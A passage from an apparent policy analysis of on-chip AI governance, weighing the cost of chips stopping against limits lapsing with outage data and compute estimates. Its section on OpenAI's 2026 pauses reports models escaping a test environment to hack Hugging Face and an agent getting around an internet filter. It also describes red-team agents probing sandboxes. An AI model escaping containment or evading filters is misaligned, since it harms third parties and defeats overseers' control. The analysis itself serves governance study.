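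- An export scheme covers only chips sold abroad. A stop costs $5 billion and a lapse $1 billion. Sabotage again adds one point, but evasion adds 50, because smugglers will certainly try.

| Scheme | Expected yearly loss if chips stop | Expected yearly loss if limits lapse | Better default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic, accidents only | $500 million | $50 million | Run on |
| Domestic, with deliberate acts | $1 billion | $250 million | Run on |
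| Export, accidents only | $50 million | $10 million | Run on |
| Export, with deliberate acts | $100 million | $510 million | Stop |

Accounting for deliberate acts changes the answer for the export scheme from running on to stopping, even though a stop there causes five times the loss of a lapse. A baseline ruleset would cause smaller losses of both kinds, so its designer would have to add them together.

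### What large outages have cost

The best-measured recent failure began on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Gorelick (2024) describes a "days-long" incident that grounded planes and shut businesses. Microsoft offered a recovery tool on a USB stick, and TechTarget quotes Microsoft's advice that some machines might have to be wiped and set up again.

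The usual loss figure for the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. According to Cyber Daily, it used monitoring data on the services of more than 6,000 technology businesses rather than the victims' accounts. The figure leaves out smaller firms, public bodies, most of the world outside the United States, and the time that stranded passengers lost.

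Parametrix put the average loss at $44 million a company. Dividing the $5.4 billion total by $44 million gives about 123, so this average must cover only the companies that the outage hit. Airlines lost $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. The update reached every airline in the Fortune 500, about three quarters of the healthcare companies and banks, and 5% of the manufacturers. Healthcare had the largest total loss, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). The fault affected under 1% of Windows machines, and the losses were this large because of where those machines were. The number of governed chips would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of stopping them without information about what they were doing.

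The Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure of October 2025 is closer to a loss of AI chips, because customers lost rented computing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* dates it from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, Pacific time. A database service failed first and recovered in just under three hours, but problems in other parts of the system made the whole event last about five times as long. After an outage of the signing authority, chips might also take longer to return to normal than the authority itself.

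CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports an estimate by the risk-modelling firm CyberCube that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations, and possibly 70,000 in all, including Snapchat, Coinbase and Venmo. CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million, probably near the low end, because AWS recovered quickly and might reimburse customers. Insured losses can be a small part of the total. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Owners of governed chips would probably bear most of the cost of a wrongful stop too, unless the law made the signing authority pay.

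These figures could overstate or understate the cost of a stop. Airlines don't run their check-in desks on AI accelerators, so stopping every such chip for a day might do less damage than the CrowdStrike outage did. But a stop could last for months, and customers couldn't switch suppliers if every supplier depended on the same authority. The $50 billion in the domestic example, about nine times the CrowdStrike estimate, seems possible for a long stop but far too high for a short one.

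### How much depends on AI

AI services have also had outages. On 10 June 2025, up to 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, and availability of OpenAI's service for software developers fell to 75%. OpenAI traced the failures to a routine operating-system update that cut servers off from the network. Service did not fully recover until 3 p.m., 13 hours after errors reached their peak. OpenAI gave no estimate of what its customers lost. Most requests still succeeded, so the outage is weak evidence of what would happen if all of them failed.

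Sales and forecasts are a poor guide to how much users depend on AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company's latest model would bring a boom in entrepreneurship and economic growth, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). Even if it does, a firm that uses AI to draft letters could write them by hand for a week, while a hospital that has let go of the staff who used to read its scans could not manage that long without AI.

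Computer security may be the clearest case of growing dependence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It already uses AI to monitor its own models, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If governed chips stopped, defenders who relied on them would lose their protection, while attackers with older, ungoverned chips would keep their AI tools.

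### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused part of its own work, which gives some idea of what a narrower stop would involve. The first pause followed an incident in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused inference in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the newest models it meant to release.

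OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that small-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued in the meantime. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within days of restarting the large run.

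The second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter that should have kept it off the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any inference in which they used tools. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference, which suggests customers kept the models they already had.

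So a developer can stop frontier research for a week or two without closing its services. OpenAI could do this because it knew what each job was for. After the July incident, it reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart. A chip would have to tell these jobs apart using only the operations and data it could measure. Much of the danger came from research models using tools, which is inference, so a fallback that blocked only large training clusters would have let it continue.

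OpenAI also needed AI to end the pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. After the first incident, OpenAI had moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments before other research. A governed chip that stopped all research would stop this work too, unless somebody had signed it in advance.

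We can learn less about cost from the pauses. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and a company will mostly choose pauses it can tolerate. OpenAI expects to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A stop caused by a lost key might come at the worst moment in a project and last much longer than 11 days.

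### What released chips could train

Suppose a lapse frees 100,000 chips of the H100 class, each able to perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. A 30-day month has 2.59 million seconds, which gives

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

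Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so comparisons rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Lucid Computing's reference figure for a frontier run is 10<sup>27</sup>. In a month, the freed chips could therefore do about five times the work used to train GPT-4, but only about a fifth of the work used to train Grok 4 and a tenth of Lucid's figure.

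| Chips released | Operations in 30 days | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about 8 years |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | about 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | about 29 days |

The table assumes that all the chips can work together, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips spread across 50 warehouses would do worse. An owner who starts from an existing model, perhaps a stolen one, could do much better, because improving a model usually takes less computing than training one from scratch.

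It also assumes the lapse removes every limit. If the last rules stay in force instead, the only harm is what newer rules would have prevented.

### Harm that ends when control returns

Some of the harm from a lapse ends when the lapse ends. A smuggler who rents out unlicensed chips loses the income once the chips need a licence again, and an excluded laboratory can no longer run its simulations.

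A trained model is different, because its owner can copy it. A model with 70 billion weights, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory stick. Copies could keep running on a few ungoverned chips, or on governed chips that had fallen back to a baseline. Restoring control over the original 100,000 chips would not recover the copies.

A stop can do permanent harm too. A patient may die because a scan went unread, and a small company may fail during a month without service. With Petrie's off-switch, losing the key also makes the hardware worthless, a loss of $3 billion for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

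A stop causes losses steadily from the first day, while a lapse may do most of its harm later. Suppose a stop costs $200 million a day, and a lapse costs $20 million a day plus $50 billion in permanent harm once somebody finishes training a dangerous model. If that model needs as much computing as Grok 4 did, training it on 100,000 chips would take 145 days.

| Length of outage | Cost of a stop | Cost of a lapse |
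| --- | --- | --- |
| 43 days | $8.6 billion | about $0.9 billion |
| 200 days | $40 billion | $54 billion |

With these numbers, it is better to run on through a short outage and stop during a long one, which is roughly what a large reserve of licences achieves. But running on for less than 145 days can still be unsafe, because an owner may have trained most of the model before the outage began. An owner can also keep a half-trained model on disk when control returns and resume training in the next lapse. An owner who causes the lapse by blocking messages can make it last as long as the training requires.

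### How the purpose changes the answer

For export enforcement, the strongest reason to stop is that evasion is likely. The harm from smuggling is less certain, because a lapse may speed up the excluded country's projects only slightly if it can buy or make enough other chips. A wrongful stop would mostly hurt lawful foreign customers, and a government choosing the default for chips abroad may not give those customers' losses much weight.

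A domestic regulator usually knows where the chips are and can cut their power, so it can still control them after a licence expires. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If the companies obeyed, a lapse in on-chip control would do less harm. But a wrongful stop would harm the country's own hospitals, banks and voters.

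An international limit on training has the widest range of possible answers. Suppose a signing deadlock or a lost key would stop the chips in 10% of years, and limits would lapse in 20% of years if the chips ran on. The harm that would justify stopping then depends on how much the stop shuts down:

- If a stop halts every use and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $20 billion a year, and stopping is better only if a lapse does more than $100 billion of harm.
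- If it halts only frontier research and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the threshold falls to $5 billion.

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. Someone who thinks each lapse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a year's output would put the expected harm above $100 billion and stop the chips in both cases. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would put the expected harm from this risk at about $100 million and, if a lapse did little other damage, would let the chips run in both cases. So people who agree about outages and hardware can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how dangerous the next models are.

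They may also disagree about which stops are wrongful. Somebody who believes that frontier AI needs every major state's consent would see a deadlock as a refusal and think the chips should stop. On that view, most of the 10% drops out of p<sub>s</sub>, and the case for stopping becomes much stronger.

### How the share of governed chips changes it

Suppose the world has ten million H100-class chips and a developer wants to finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, this takes about 320,000 chips. If 90% of chips are governed, a million are ungoverned, which is enough for three such runs at once. A lapse then adds little, because a determined developer would not need the governed chips. If 99% are governed, only 100,000 are ungoverned, and the run would take 290 days even if one developer could gather them all.

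The harm of a lapse therefore stays low until the governed share is high, and then rises quickly. In practice it would start to rise at a lower share than these figures show, because the ungoverned chips are spread among many owners. For export enforcement, the relevant figure is the governed share of chips in the excluded country. A state with a large domestic chip industry might gain little from a lapse even if every American chip were governed.

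A stop likewise does more harm as the share of governed chips rises. If half the world's chips are ungoverned, a cloud service can try to move its most urgent work to them, though prices would soar. If 99% are governed, it has almost no other chips to use. The choice of default therefore matters more when the governed share is higher, but this doesn't show which default is right.

### What to measure

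Drills would be the most direct way to measure the disruption a stop would cause. A hospital, a bank and a cloud company could each switch off their AI systems for a planned day and record what staff did by hand, what they moved elsewhere and what didn't get done. A second drill should last a week, because many organisations can get through one day by postponing work. Developers that pause their training could publish how many chips stood idle and how long each project was delayed.

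The bypass tests and the chip inventory that would help settle the argument over bargaining power would also help estimate the harm from a lapse, especially if the inventory recorded which ungoverned chips sit in clusters large enough for training. Customs officers could count the governed chips that turn up where they should not be. Safety evaluators could record how much computing went into each model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and track how fast that amount was falling.

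These figures don't have to be exact. In the export example, stopping is better as long as the yearly chance of a lapse is above 10%, so the choice is the same at 30% or 60%. In the domestic example, running on is better unless a lapse would do more than $20 billion of harm, four times the assumed figure. Whoever funds the measurements should start with the figure closest to the point where the choice would change.
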